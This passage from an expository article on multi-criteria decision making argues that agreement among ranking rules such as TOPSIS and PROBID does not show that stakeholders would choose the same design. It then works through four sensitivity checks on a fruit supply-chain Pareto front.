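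### Agreement is not a test of whether the choice was right

None of these comparisons tests whether a rule picks the solution that stakeholders would pick themselves. Wang and colleagues chose illustrative inputs for their subjective weighting methods, Nabavi and colleagues calculated every weight from the data, and Nair, not the people of Timbila, set the microgrid weights. Researchers also set the weights in the insurance study. The experiments can show that a choice is fragile, but stakeholders may not want even a stable choice.

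Counting how many rules choose the same solution doesn't fill the gap. PROBID agrees with TOPSIS most often, but it shares the vector normalisation and much of the geometry, so it would tend to repeat any mistake caused by either. *Are MCDA Methods Benchmarkable?* compares TOPSIS, VIKOR and two other rules using coefficients of ranking similarity, which have the same limitation.

Newer selection rules also assume a preference. *New decision-making methods for ranking of non-dominated points for multi-objective optimization problems* (2024) proposes a formula for convex problems that selects a solution at which the objectives have nearly equal importance. Testing the formula on more Pareto fronts can't establish whether a given committee wants the objectives to have nearly equal importance.

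Comparing people's stated weights with the designs they choose separately would test selection rules as well as normalisation methods. These choices would be an imperfect standard, since a person looking at 200 designs may overlook a good one. Researchers could reduce that problem by showing each person a few designs at a time and repeating some of the questions.

### Checks worth making

Until someone runs such a test, an analyst can at least check how much a recommendation depends on the method. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* advises repeating the ranking with other normalisations, weights and rules where necessary. Few people seem to do so. *Sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision making*, a review of 1,374 articles published between 2000 and 2023, reports that only 9.5% of studies included a sensitivity analysis.

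The evidence supports four checks, and the Pareto front for the fruit supply chain illustrates what they can reveal. Suppose the supply chain's managers say that cost and responsiveness matter equally.

1. **Report the effective weights.** Under vector normalisation, cost gets 72% of the effective weight, which isn't what the managers asked for. Range normalisation gives 50%, provided they accept that the full range of cost, 1.48 million, matters as much as the full range of responsiveness, 0.077. TOPSIS then picks the design that costs 5.71 million.
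2. **Vary the weights.** That design stays first only while the weight on cost is between 0.48 and 0.55. Few managers could defend a weight that precisely, so they should also look at the designs that win on either side, which cost 5.94 million and 5.54 million.
3. **Remove the extreme points.** Deleting the most expensive design leaves the choice unchanged. So does deleting the cheapest, but the lead over the 5.94 million design then shrinks from 0.699 against 0.686 to 0.690 against 0.689.
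4. **Compare a second rule with the same normalisation and weights.** The design nearest to the ideal is again the one at 5.71 million, while a weighted sum picks the one at 5.94 million.

After the checks, the managers have a short list and can decide without a formula whether raising responsiveness from 0.799 to 0.812 is worth another 230,000.
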